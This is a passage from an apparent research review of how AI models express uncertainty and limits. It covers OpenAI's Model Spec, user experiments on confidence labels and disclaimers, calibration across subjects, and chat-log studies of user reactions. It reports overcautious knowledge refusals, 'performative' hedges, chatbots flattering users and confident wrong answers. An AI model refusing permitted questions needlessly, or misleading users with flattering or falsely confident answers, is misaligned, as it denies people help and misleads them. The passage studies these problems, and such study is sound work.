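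The ranking also penalizes needless hedging, since it places a confident right answer above a hedged one. But it doesn't determine when a model should guess, because it orders the outcomes without assigning them values. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and no answer scores 0. If a wrong answer scores −0.1, the model should decline only when its chance of being right is below 9 percent. If a wrong answer scores −9, the model should decline whenever that chance is below 90 percent. Both sets of scores fit the ranking. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, call the ranking "vague" for this reason.

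The 2025 document also advises models to express doubt whenever it would or should change what the user does, and to do so more explicitly when a mistake could do serious harm. By default, models should use phrases such as "I think" or "I'm not sure" and avoid percentages unless asked. This keeps the conversation natural but gives up the clarity readers gained when a number accompanied the words in the experiment by Wintle and colleagues.

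OpenAI did not want models to refuse too readily either. In one of the document's examples, a model gets a blurry photograph of a pill bottle. Answering "I can't answer that" and guessing that the pill looks like ibuprofen are both violations. The model should explain that it can't read the label and ask for the name of the medicine. In another example, a model gets a hard mathematics problem. A confident wrong solution and "This question is too hard for me" are both violations. If the model tries two approaches, says that it failed and offers to continue, OpenAI sees only minor issues. These examples fit the research on refusals, in which people objected least when the assistant gave a reason or offered another way forward.

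OpenAI has revised its Model Spec twice since August 2026. The August update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. On 29 October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says includes being truthful about what a model is uncertain about. The new version also drops much of the detailed guidance on style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

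Published rules describe what a developer wants, which can differ from what its models do. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, likens the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec to Anthropic's constitution, the written principles Anthropic uses to guide its models. It also reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the revised rules and is looking for new ways to train them to do so.

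## Do the effects differ between subjects such as medicine, mathematics and everyday advice?

There is little sign that statements about an AI system's limits work better in one subject than in another. In an experiment with 5,151 people, those who saw a medical answer trusted it less than others trusted answers about gardening or mathematics. But stating high or low confidence shifted ratings only slightly, and the size of the shift did not detectably differ between the three subjects. Subject makes a clearer difference to how well models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It does so better in professional subjects such as law and medicine than in natural science and formal reasoning, so hedges based on confidence should be better targeted in the professional subjects.

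### Where people want to hear about doubt

For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people, surveyed 1,000 others and then ran the experiment. All the participants lived in the United States and used AI chatbots at least once a month. The survey asked how important it would be to know when a chatbot was not confident in its answer, in various subjects. The table shows the results alongside those of *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), which asked 2,002 British adults how much they trusted information from chatbots.

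| Subject | Important to know when the AI is unsure (US, %) | Trust its information at least somewhat (UK, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 79 | 67 |
| Law | 77 | 69 |
| Finance | 72 | not asked |
| Everyday information | 59 | not asked |
| Relationships | 58 | 38 |
| Role-play and games | 42 | not asked |

People seem to want warnings where a mistake could have serious consequences, rather than where they trust chatbots least. In the British survey, people trusted chatbots by far the least on relationship advice, yet fewer Americans wanted to know when a chatbot was unsure about relationships than about health or law. People who want to know about doubt also don't necessarily ask about it. Asking for a confidence rating was one of the two least common ways the Americans checked an answer, while looking for more information online was among the most common.

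### What "85 percent confident" means to users

The eight interviewees, aged 16 to 29, looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects. They all wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several people switched between meanings within a single interview.

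Someone who reads 85 percent as the chance that the answer is right may check all of it, while someone who thinks the system has verified the answer may check nothing. Interviewees suggested that chatbots should explain where the number comes from.

Most of them preferred percentages to the labels "high" and "low", though some found a label enough for a simple question. One person wanted to see 100% for a question about a drug.

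### A plant, a block and a drug

In the experiment, each person studied one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The screenshot showed one of three questions, with either a right or a wrong answer.

| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer | Rated accuracy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to care for a snake plant | Water sparingly, keep out of direct sun | Water every day, place in direct sun | 3.73 |
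| Acceleration of a 2 kg block pushed with a force of 4 newtons | 2 metres per second squared | 8 metres per second squared | 3.75 |
| Dose of labetalol for high blood pressure | Start at 100 mg twice a day | Start at 500 mg twice a day | 3.60 |

(The ratings average over right and wrong answers and come from people who saw a statement of confidence.)

There were six displays:

- the answer alone
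- a label reading "high confidence" or "low confidence"
- the same information in a more prominent chat bubble
- a confidence of 85 or 30 percent
- icons for the sources
- source icons plus a sentence expressing confidence or doubt

The doubtful sentence for the block suggested "disagreement in the math world" about a basic law of physics. The researchers added confident and doubtful sentences to both right and wrong answers, so these sentences, like Kim's randomly placed hedges, did not indicate which answers were wrong.

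People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, rating the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong ones at 3.63. If the ratings follow bell curves, that is an AUC of about 0.55. The chatbot's stated confidence affected ratings as much as whether the answer was right, with averages of 3.77 for high confidence and 3.62 for low. If the chatbot had stated high confidence only when it was right, the two differences would have added together, but the AUC would still have been only about 0.59, at least until people learned to pay more attention to the statements.

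The format made little difference. Labels earned the most initial trust, followed by source icons, and both scored significantly higher than percentages, by 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations. None of the displays differed significantly from the answer alone. The interviewees liked percentages, but percentages did not earn higher trust, perhaps because "30 percent" sounds worse than "low confidence" or "85 percent" reassures less than "high".

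Regardless of the display, people trusted the answer about the drug least. They trusted it 0.25 standard deviations less than the answer about the plant and 0.15 less than the one about the block. The effect of high or low confidence on rated accuracy did not differ significantly between subjects, and neither did people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Warren and colleagues write that confidence displays seemed less effective for medical questions, but their tests do not show this.

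Participants then learned whether the answer was right. Trust fell by 1.42 points if it was wrong and rose by 0.45 if it was right, and the differences between displays disappeared. A statement of confidence adds nothing once the reader knows the truth, so this result doesn't show that the displays are useless. Trust fell slightly more after high confidence (0.57 points on average) than after low confidence (0.41), perhaps partly because it had started higher.

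### Is medicine the least trusted subject or the most?

In Todkar's disclaimer experiment, trust differed significantly by subject. It averaged 4.15 out of 5 for medical texts, 3.85 for finance texts and 3.84 for texts about AI.

Text length does not explain why the two experiments disagree. Todkar kept all the texts to about 80 to 110 words. In the other experiment, the correct answer about the drug had about 50 words and the one about the plant had about 30, yet people trusted the plant answer more.

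Visible AI authorship is a more plausible explanation. The drug answer appeared in a chatbot screenshot, while the medical texts appeared under the heading "Context", with disclaimers that did not mention AI. But the plant answer also came from a chatbot, so authorship could explain why medicine ranked low only if people distrusted AI more on health than on other subjects. There is no sign of this in the British survey, where trust in chatbots was 67 percent for health and between 63 and 71 percent for elections, law, climate change and public services.

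The type of question probably matters most. The medical texts gave general wellness information, whereas the chatbot named a dose of a prescription drug, which few readers could judge and could hurt someone if wrong. Every version of the drug answer also told the reader to consult a health professional, which neither of the other answers did. That advice alone might have lowered trust. With only one question per subject, the experiment can't separate an effect of medicine from an effect of this question.

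Attitudes also vary between health tasks. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 500 US adults how comfortable they would be using a chatbot or a search engine for five such tasks. People consistently preferred the chatbot only for emotional companionship, and they favoured it least for medical questions.

The same experiment tested a much fuller warning than the usual small print. One group saw only "AI can make mistakes" below prepared conversations. The others first read a series of cards, each describing a risk of language models with an example. The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5, and cards about health risks lowered it more than general ones. The cards also significantly reduced the preference for chatbots over search for medical questions and for help with impairments, but not for companionship or lifestyle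 advice. The margins of error for these tasks overlap, so the effect may not have differed between them. The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI, and the experiment did not test whether anyone caught more errors.

### What the user already knows

Users also know more about some subjects than others. A user who remembers some physics can see that a chatbot multiplied force by mass when it should have divided, but few users know enough about labetalol, a blood pressure drug, to notice a wrong dose.

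People interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said they could generally spot ChatGPT's mistakes, especially on subjects they knew. They may overestimate this ability, since in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who rated their own knowledge highly were no better than others at judging a model's answers.

Even experts miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), teaching experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts objected to 44 percent of the wrong ratings and 10 percent of the right ones, a sensitivity of about 1.1. They caught 55 percent of the largest errors and 29 percent of the smallest. They rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the system's, whether the system was right or wrong.

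Beginners have more trouble checking a model's output. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) cites research in which new programmers struggled to do this and came to rely on the output too much. A hedge could help a beginner more than an expert, because the beginner has fewer other clues that an answer may be wrong, but it could also leave her with a doubt she can't resolve. No experiment appears to have given the same hedges to experts and beginners.

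Experts may welcome knowledge refusals more than other people do. Most of the researchers interviewed for *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) preferred a system that admitted its limits to one that attempted an unreliable answer. Nahar's participants, who liked refusals least, did not need the answers for their work.

Knowing about AI is different from knowing the subject. Zhou and colleagues gave participants a two-question test of how language models work. Without the cards, people who scored lower trusted AI more and felt more confident about when to rely on it. The cards reduced trust most among these lower scorers. Higher scorers who read the cards felt more confident about when to rely on AI than higher scorers who had not read them. These tests were exploratory.

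### What a mistake would cost

When the stakes are high, as with the paracetamol dose, more suspicion of every answer is justified. Trust in the answer about labetalol was lower whether the dose was right or wrong, which is consistent with this.

High stakes could also help people catch errors by prompting them to check. In the American survey, 39 percent said that an important or high-stakes subject led them to double-check. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which users knew that models invent facts but examined answers closely only when an error would have serious consequences. The screenshot experiment could not measure this effect because none of the participants were going to take the drug.

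According to Ulmer and colleagues, people hedge more when they discuss serious consequences. A reader may therefore take "I'm not sure" as ordinary caution in a medical answer but as real doubt in an answer about a plant.

Models' wording can shift with the subject too. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models simulated predictions and asked them to choose a phrase such as "likely" or "very unlikely" for each. The predictions concerned floods, cancer, drug reactions, gambling, restaurants or hikes to see the northern lights. The subject alone could change how well the phrases followed the order of the underlying probabilities. The subject mattered less when the researchers gave the models summary figures, so the models did not have to work out the probability themselves.

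To isolate how stakes affect users, researchers would have to keep the question the same and change only what depends on the answer. Comparing a question about a plant with one about a drug also changes how familiar the subject is and how easily people can check the answer.

### How well models' confidence works in each subject

In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions each and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The table gives the average AUC for six groups of subjects. The last column uses the earlier bell-curve estimate, with half of the wrong answers hedged.

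| Subject group | AUC | Right answers hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Professional (law, medicine, accounting) | 0.750 | 17% |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 23% |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 23% |
| Humanities | 0.688 | 24% |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 28% |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 29% |

The professional group scored significantly higher than every other group except factual recall. Cacioli suggests that a professional question often depends on one specific fact, which a model has either learned or not, while formal reasoning can go wrong after several plausible steps. The study did not test this explanation.

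Hedges may therefore do the most good on professional questions, where the models also made the most errors, getting 82.8 percent right. If users respond as Kim's participants did to first-person hedges, hedging helps overall only when models hedge wrong answers about 2.1 times as often as right ones, and the table's estimate is 2.9. In the humanities, the models were right 92.2 percent of the time, so the required ratio is higher, at 5.2, but the estimate is only 2.0. These averages include some very weak models.

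The ranking holds for the 33 models as a group, but not for each model. When Cacioli split the questions into random halves, a model's strong and weak subjects in one half barely predicted those in the other. Subjects in the same group were also no more alike than subjects in different groups. A developer therefore can't set cut-offs from a model's scores in the atlas and has to test the model on the questions its users ask.

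*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), which used trivia questions, also found that confidence was least informative on science and technology for all four models. It was most informative on popular culture for three of them. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes the evidence for differences between subjects as early.

A model's confidence can rank its answers well and still be poorly calibrated. Law is in the group of subjects with the highest AUC, but *I-CALM* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini, an older model, was notably worse calibrated on law and engineering than on most other subjects. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) found that nearly every method of measuring confidence was severely miscalibrated on a set of medical examination questions, while calibration on finance and mathematics was moderate. A warning based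 on ranking could work in law or medicine even where a displayed percentage would mislead.

Calibration can vary as much within a subject as between subjects, so an average over all of medicine can hide a weak spot. The model in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) was usually too cautious, with 75 to 85 percent confidence under conditions where it was always right. But on cases that mixed signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression, it was right 44 percent of the time with 73 percent confidence, though there were only nine such trials.

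Specialist training does not necessarily help either. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a general Llama model with a version adapted for medicine and found the medical version less accurate and more overconfident. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) reports that earlier studies consistently found models overconfident when answering questions about medical images.

In mathematics, the results depend on the model and the difficulty. On formal proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and above 0.4 for several other models. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra greatly overestimated its chances on the open research problems, but Khaitan and colleagues found that its estimates still had an AUC of 0.714, so they were of some use for deciding which proofs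 to check first.

Some models are consistently overconfident or underconfident on every kind of question. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found Claude Opus 4.6 underconfident on all four types it tested. But Ulmer and colleagues found that a commercial model's calibration could differ drastically between subjects, as could its choice between words and numbers to express confidence. A user who has learned what a model's hedges mean in one subject may therefore misread them in another.

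### Which subjects researchers have tested

Experiments with users cover far fewer subjects than tests of models do.

| Subject | What experiments have measured in users |
|---|---|
| Medicine | Whether people catch wrong answers, with several kinds of hedge |
| Programming | Whether marks on doubtful code help programmers |
| Mathematics and gardening | Ratings of a single question each |
| Finance | Ratings of texts with and without disclaimers, not of right and wrong answers |
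| Personal conflicts | Effects of warnings that a chatbot may flatter its user |
| Law | Apparently nothing that isolates legal questions |

The programming experiment, *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), gave 30 programmers code suggestions from an AI system. Highlighting the parts the model had given a low probability was no better than highlighting nothing, much like the shaded words in the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues. Highlighting the parts a programmer was likely to edit worked better. Warren and colleagues report that it helped programmers finish faster and that programmers preferred it. Programmers can also run the code to see if it works, but there is no equivalent check for a drug dose.

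Law is the most noticeable gap in the research, because Americans wanted to be told about uncertainty in legal answers almost as much as in health answers. Bo and colleagues used logic questions from a law school admission test, but these required no legal knowledge. A legal answer can also be right in one country and wrong in another, so "this applies in England" may be more useful to a reader than a confidence of 85 percent.

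## What do limit statements do to a whole conversation and to repeated use?

In hundreds of thousands of real exchanges with chatbots, users questioned answers with uncertain wording only slightly more often than other answers. In one experiment, people preferred an assistant that asked for missing details before answering, but they spent less time reviewing its answers and accepted more of the faulty ones. Over a longer series of questions, a few confidently stated errors made people more cautious for the rest of the session. Nobody appears to have measured whether people who see hedges for weeks stop noticing them.

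### How a hedge invites a correction

In grounding, a speaker looks for evidence that the listener has understood, such as a nod or a fitting reply, and the listener supplies it. When something goes wrong, one of them *repairs* it by rephrasing, asking or correcting. Speakers repair most of their own mistakes, often before the listener can respond.

Suppose a parent asks for the daily limit of paracetamol without mentioning that the patient is a child. The reply "4 grams" doesn't show that the assistant has assumed an adult. "4 grams, if this is for an adult" shows the assumption, and the parent can correct it in the next message. "I'm not sure, but I think it is 4 grams" is less useful here, because it gives the parent a reason to be careful but doesn't show which detail is missing.

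In speech, people also express doubt through pauses, "um" and questions such as "isn't it?". In *Embrace your incompetence! Designing appropriate CUI communication through an ecological approach*, Becker, Doyle and Edwards (2022) argue that most synthetic voices lack these signs, so listeners assume the system is competent. In research they cite, adding such signs made a synthetic voice sound uncertain without making it sound less natural.

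Cuadra, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Look at Me When I Talk to You*, filmed 21 people asking Amazon's voice assistant Alexa simple questions. This produced 597 clips of reactions to right answers and 458 of reactions to wrong or failed ones. Alexa answered in a definite tone, without limit statements, and the researchers noticed that this made people slower to realise that an answer was wrong. A person who was unsure would have hedged. The listener would then have signalled more clearly whether the answer was right, and the speaker would have watched more closely for that signal.

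This was an informal observation. The researchers did not measure how long people took to notice errors, or compare definite answers with hedged ones. Some of Alexa's failures were also easy to recognise. In the paper's opening example, someone asks how to spell "seven" and Alexa spells "salmon". A listener might never notice a wrong dose given in the same definite tone.

When 125 online workers watched silent clips and judged whether the people in them had got what they wanted, the workers were right 53 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers had hoped that a system could detect its mistakes from the user's face and correct itself. A text chatbot can't see faces, so it learns of a misunderstanding only if the user writes back.

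### Failures that users let pass

Users often give no sign that a conversation with an AI has gone wrong. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied 100,000 English conversations from 2023 and 2024. These came from WildChat, a collection of chats from people who let researchers publish them in return for free access to ChatGPT. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged problems in 63 percent of the conversations. In 79 percent of these failures, the user gave no sign of a problem. In 12 percent the user reacted, and in 9 percent the user reacted to some problems and missed others. One of the three most common patterns was a confident wrong answer that the user accepted.

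The 79 percent overstates how often users overlook errors. In 63 percent of all conversations, the user sent only one message, so no objection could appear. In longer conversations, users did not react to 50 percent of failures. In the most common pattern, the user left with the request unresolved, and some of these users may have left because they had spotted the mistake.

The labels are also less certain than they seem. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed closely on which conversations had failed, with a kappa of 0.84 (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). But both relied on the same signals, such as "user corrects AI", which they and a third model had already tagged. When they judged the conversations directly, kappa was 0.62.

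Two of the signals record whether the AI asserted a limit to its knowledge and whether it hedged. The models agreed fairly well on the first (kappa = 0.72), less well on the second (0.57), and even less well on whether a hedge was appropriate (0.35). Potts and Sudhof used these signals to classify failures and did not report how often the AI hedged or whether users objected more when it did. They also left out conversations in which the AI refused at once and nothing further happened, which would exclude many knowledge refusals.

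They give one figure on how hedging has changed, from a test in which newer models answered 2,000 of the single-message requests again. Hedges that the labelling models classed as "performative", presumably because they expressed no real doubt, fell from 84 in the original answers to 3 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Failures fell from 42 percent to under 10 percent. Most of the remaining failures again counted as invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user read the new answers.

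### When users question an answer

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked directly at what users wrote after an uncertain answer. They paired 489,283 chatbot answers with the user's next message, using WildChat and ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people had shared publicly. In 368,644 pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. A language model sorted these replies into three groups:

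- *checking*, such as "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?"
- *challenging*, such as pointing out an error or proposing a different answer
- *accepting*, which means carrying on without doing either

Users checked or challenged 28.7 percent of the answers. The table shows how this varied with the answer's wording, after adjusting for topic, length, model and position in the conversation. Each ratio compares answers that have the feature with answers that lack it. For example, if users checked 100 answers without the feature for every 700 they accepted, a ratio of 1.10 would mean they checked 110 answers with the feature for every 700 they accepted.

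| Feature of the answer | Checking, relative to accepting | Challenging, relative to accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain wording | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Confident wording | 0.96 (could be chance) | 1.08 |
| Suggestion to check | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

Uncertain wording went with slightly more checking and an even smaller increase in challenging. The difference was clearer in technical help, where users checked more (a ratio of 1.08) and challenged less (0.86) after an uncertain answer. Grounding would predict this if users took the hedge as an invitation to sort out the problem together. Among people seeking information, refusals went with more of both, but the ratio was higher for challenging (2.93) than for checking (1.83). Users who argue with a refusal would probably also rate it low, as participants did in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues.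 But Biswas and Lin did not separate knowledge refusals from safety refusals, which users may dispute for other reasons.

These ratios don't show that the wording caused the reaction. A model may hedge more on hard questions, where users would question the answer anyway. The ratio for uncertain wording may also be too low, because the researchers identified such wording by searching for set phrases. When a person reviewed about 20 of the matches, only 72 percent actually expressed uncertainty. A "may be" anywhere in a long answer counted, even if the main claim was firm.

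Chat logs also don't show whether people checked an answer elsewhere, the reaction that mattered most in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues. People in that experiment who saw a first-person hedge more often said they had searched the internet. If someone reads "I'm not sure, but I think it is 4 grams" and checks the packet, the log doesn't record it. If she then asks about something else, she counts as accepting the answer. If she closes the chat, Biswas and Lin exclude the answer because it has no reply, while Potts and Sudhof's method might classify the conversation as a failure that she overlooked. Neither study can establish what she believed or how much paracetamol she took.

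Asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" is also a weak check, because the system that made the claim answers the question. Users had few sources to open instead. About 31.9 percent of answers referred to research, experts or another authority, but 1.3 percent contained a web address, although the published logs may lack some links that users saw.

The logs offer some evidence on whether suspicion spreads from one answer to the next, as it may have in Kim's experiment. Users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the previous one, mostly because some conversations contained more questioning throughout. Within a single conversation, the difference was close to zero in most analyses and about 4 points in conversations with at least ten relevant exchanges. One correction for short conversations gave a higher estimate of 7.6 points. No analysis tested whether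 a hedge on one answer affected reactions to later ones.

### Asking a question instead of hedging

When an assistant is unsure because the user has left something out, it can ask a question such as "Is this for an adult or a child?" The answer resolves the uncertainty, which a hedge would leave in place. Models seldom asked such questions in the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, even when several pieces fitted the instruction.

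In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how such questions affect users. Their 180 participants each made three everyday decisions with an AI's help, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Each task had three fixed requirements. Half of the participants got a recommendation immediately, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences. One of the three recommendations met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one.

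For example, a participant needs a lock installed within a week. The assistant asks whether she wants to install it herself, and she says yes. It then recommends a lock that she can easily install herself but that takes two weeks to arrive. She could discover that this misses her deadline by rereading the requirements beside the chat.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a sound recommendation unchanged (%) | 61 | 76 |
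| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged (%) | 39 | 52 |
| Named the broken requirement (% of faulty recommendations) | 38 | 30 |
| Time spent reading the recommendation (seconds) | 81 | 55 |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the drop from 38 to 30 percent. Acceptance of sound and faulty recommendations rose by similar amounts, so the gap between them barely changed (22 points without questions and 24 with them). The questions therefore had roughly the opposite effect of a blanket warning, making people more willing to accept recommendations in general without clearly changing how well they could tell good ones from bad. Trust ratings did not differ significantly, so a trust survey would not have detected the change.

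Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. People who answered questions got recommendations that matched their preferences, and they asked for fewer changes on grounds of taste. But they also more often missed errors in the parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about. They named the broken requirement in 23 percent of cases when it concerned one of those parts, and in 37 percent when it concerned the part the assistant had not asked about. The 37 percent is almost the same as the rate for people who got no questions.

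Zheng and colleagues suggest that once someone has answered a question and seen the answer reflected in the recommendation, that part of the task feels settled. This is normal in grounding, where two people need only enough shared understanding to carry on. But a recommendation can match someone's preference perfectly and still give the wrong delivery date. The paragraphs about those parts also matched the participant's own choice, which may have made them more appealing. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

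The faults in this experiment were all broken requirements. The researchers dropped factual errors from the main study after a pilot with 21 people, in which six spotted a broken requirement and only one spotted a factual error. No group saw hedges, so it is unknown whether a question followed by a hedge, such as "I haven't confirmed the delivery date", would keep the higher satisfaction and restore some of the checking.

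### Friendly wording and the option to check

An assistant's manner can also make people less wary. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared set and got false information in reply. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a Penn State news report on the study, gives the example of a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Some replies were much more conversational than others, and participants found false claims more credible in the more conversational ones.

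The researchers also varied how people could check the reply. Some saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a verification button, which they either had to press before continuing or could ignore. The rest had neither. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button; the icon alone did not reduce it. Nearly half of those who could ignore the button pressed it.

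The icon was a standing notice, and its failure fits the weak results for other small warnings. The success of the buttons is harder to interpret. People who chose to check may already have been more suspicious, although this can't explain the effect of a button that everyone had to press. Every reply was false, so the experiment also can't show whether people who checked would still have trusted a true one.

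Yazan (2026) similarly found that a warm style indirectly raised people's agreement with a chatbot's wrong answers. People in the study could check answers with another conversational tool or a web search, but whether they did depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, not on the answer itself. A hedge may therefore do little for the people who trust chatbots most, though the study does not appear to have tested hedges.

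Tools for checking AI answers can also change people's attitudes without changing their behaviour. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used an AI system to answer questions about research papers, with and without an interface that matched each claim to its evidence. With the interface, they trusted the AI less (by 0.44 standard deviations) but did not rely on it significantly less.

### After a confident error

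A user who finds a confident mistake may treat the assistant's next answers differently. The most detailed evidence comes from the betting game run by Dhuliawala and colleagues, where people judged an AI's answers and bet on their judgments. Some groups saw a run of confident errors early in the game, and then the confidence scores became informative again.

| Confident errors seen | Average bet up to question 40 (cents) | Average bet after question 40 (cents) | Judged correctly up to question 40 (%) | Judged correctly after question 40 (%) |
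|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 92 | 92 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 87 | 88 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 86 | 90 |
| 9 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 72 | 84 |

After five confident errors, people's judgment almost returned to the level of the group that saw none, but their bets did not. They remained cautious even though they were again reading the scores well. (The recovery in judgment is less certain than the table suggests, because the paper's text gives 78 percent for a group that saw five errors.)

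The group in the top row also saw many wrong answers, about 30 percent of the total, but the AI's confidence was between 20 and 55 percent for those answers, compared with 45 to 85 percent for right ones. These people learned to bet more as the game went on. Wrong answers evidently did not discourage them when the confidence scores for those answers were generally lower. This supports hedging doubtful answers even when the user will eventually find the error, provided that people respond to verbal hedges as they do to numbers.

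Distrust also spread between subjects. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind of question and by 0.53 cents on the other. If an assistant makes confident errors in one subject, users may therefore rely on it less in subjects where it does well.

The game lasted under seven minutes on average, and participants learned the truth after every question. The researchers note that people often use such systems in bursts, and that the gaps between sessions might weaken trust or distrust. Without feedback, trust may even grow. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), 302 people wrote with the help of a language model, and their trust in it rose by 0.11 points per turn on a seven-point scale, mainly among those who had started with little trust. Their confidence in their own ability fell at about the same rate. This study also covered only a single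 session, and the rise in trust may not have been warranted.

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, how false but plausible statements from chatbots had affected their trust. About half said these errors had not changed their trust, 20 percent reported a small loss, and 31 percent a significant one. Some said they trusted the chatbot on minor questions but doubted it on important ones. But the survey asked people only once, so it relies on their memory of how much they used to trust chatbots. A few seem to have lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example of an error.

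### Weeks of hedges

No one has yet measured whether people respond less to hedges as they see more of them. The experiments on hedging each lasted a single session, and each participant in Kim's saw four hedges, as many as a regular user might see in a morning.

With repeated use, people may start to ignore hedges if most of them fall on right answers, or learn to take them seriously if most fall on errors. Needless hedges early on could do lasting harm, as five of them seemed to in the betting game. But unlike the players in that game, someone who never checks an answer has no way to learn whether the hedges deserve attention.

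To measure the effect of repeated hedges, researchers would have to give people an assistant for several weeks, let them ask their own questions, and randomly vary how often it hedged correct answers. They could compare how often people opened a source after the first few hedges and after the hundredth. Chat logs from regular users would be cheaper but harder to interpret. If someone asks "Are you sure?" less often each month, they may have stopped noticing the hedges, or they may have learned which hedged answers to check elsewhere.
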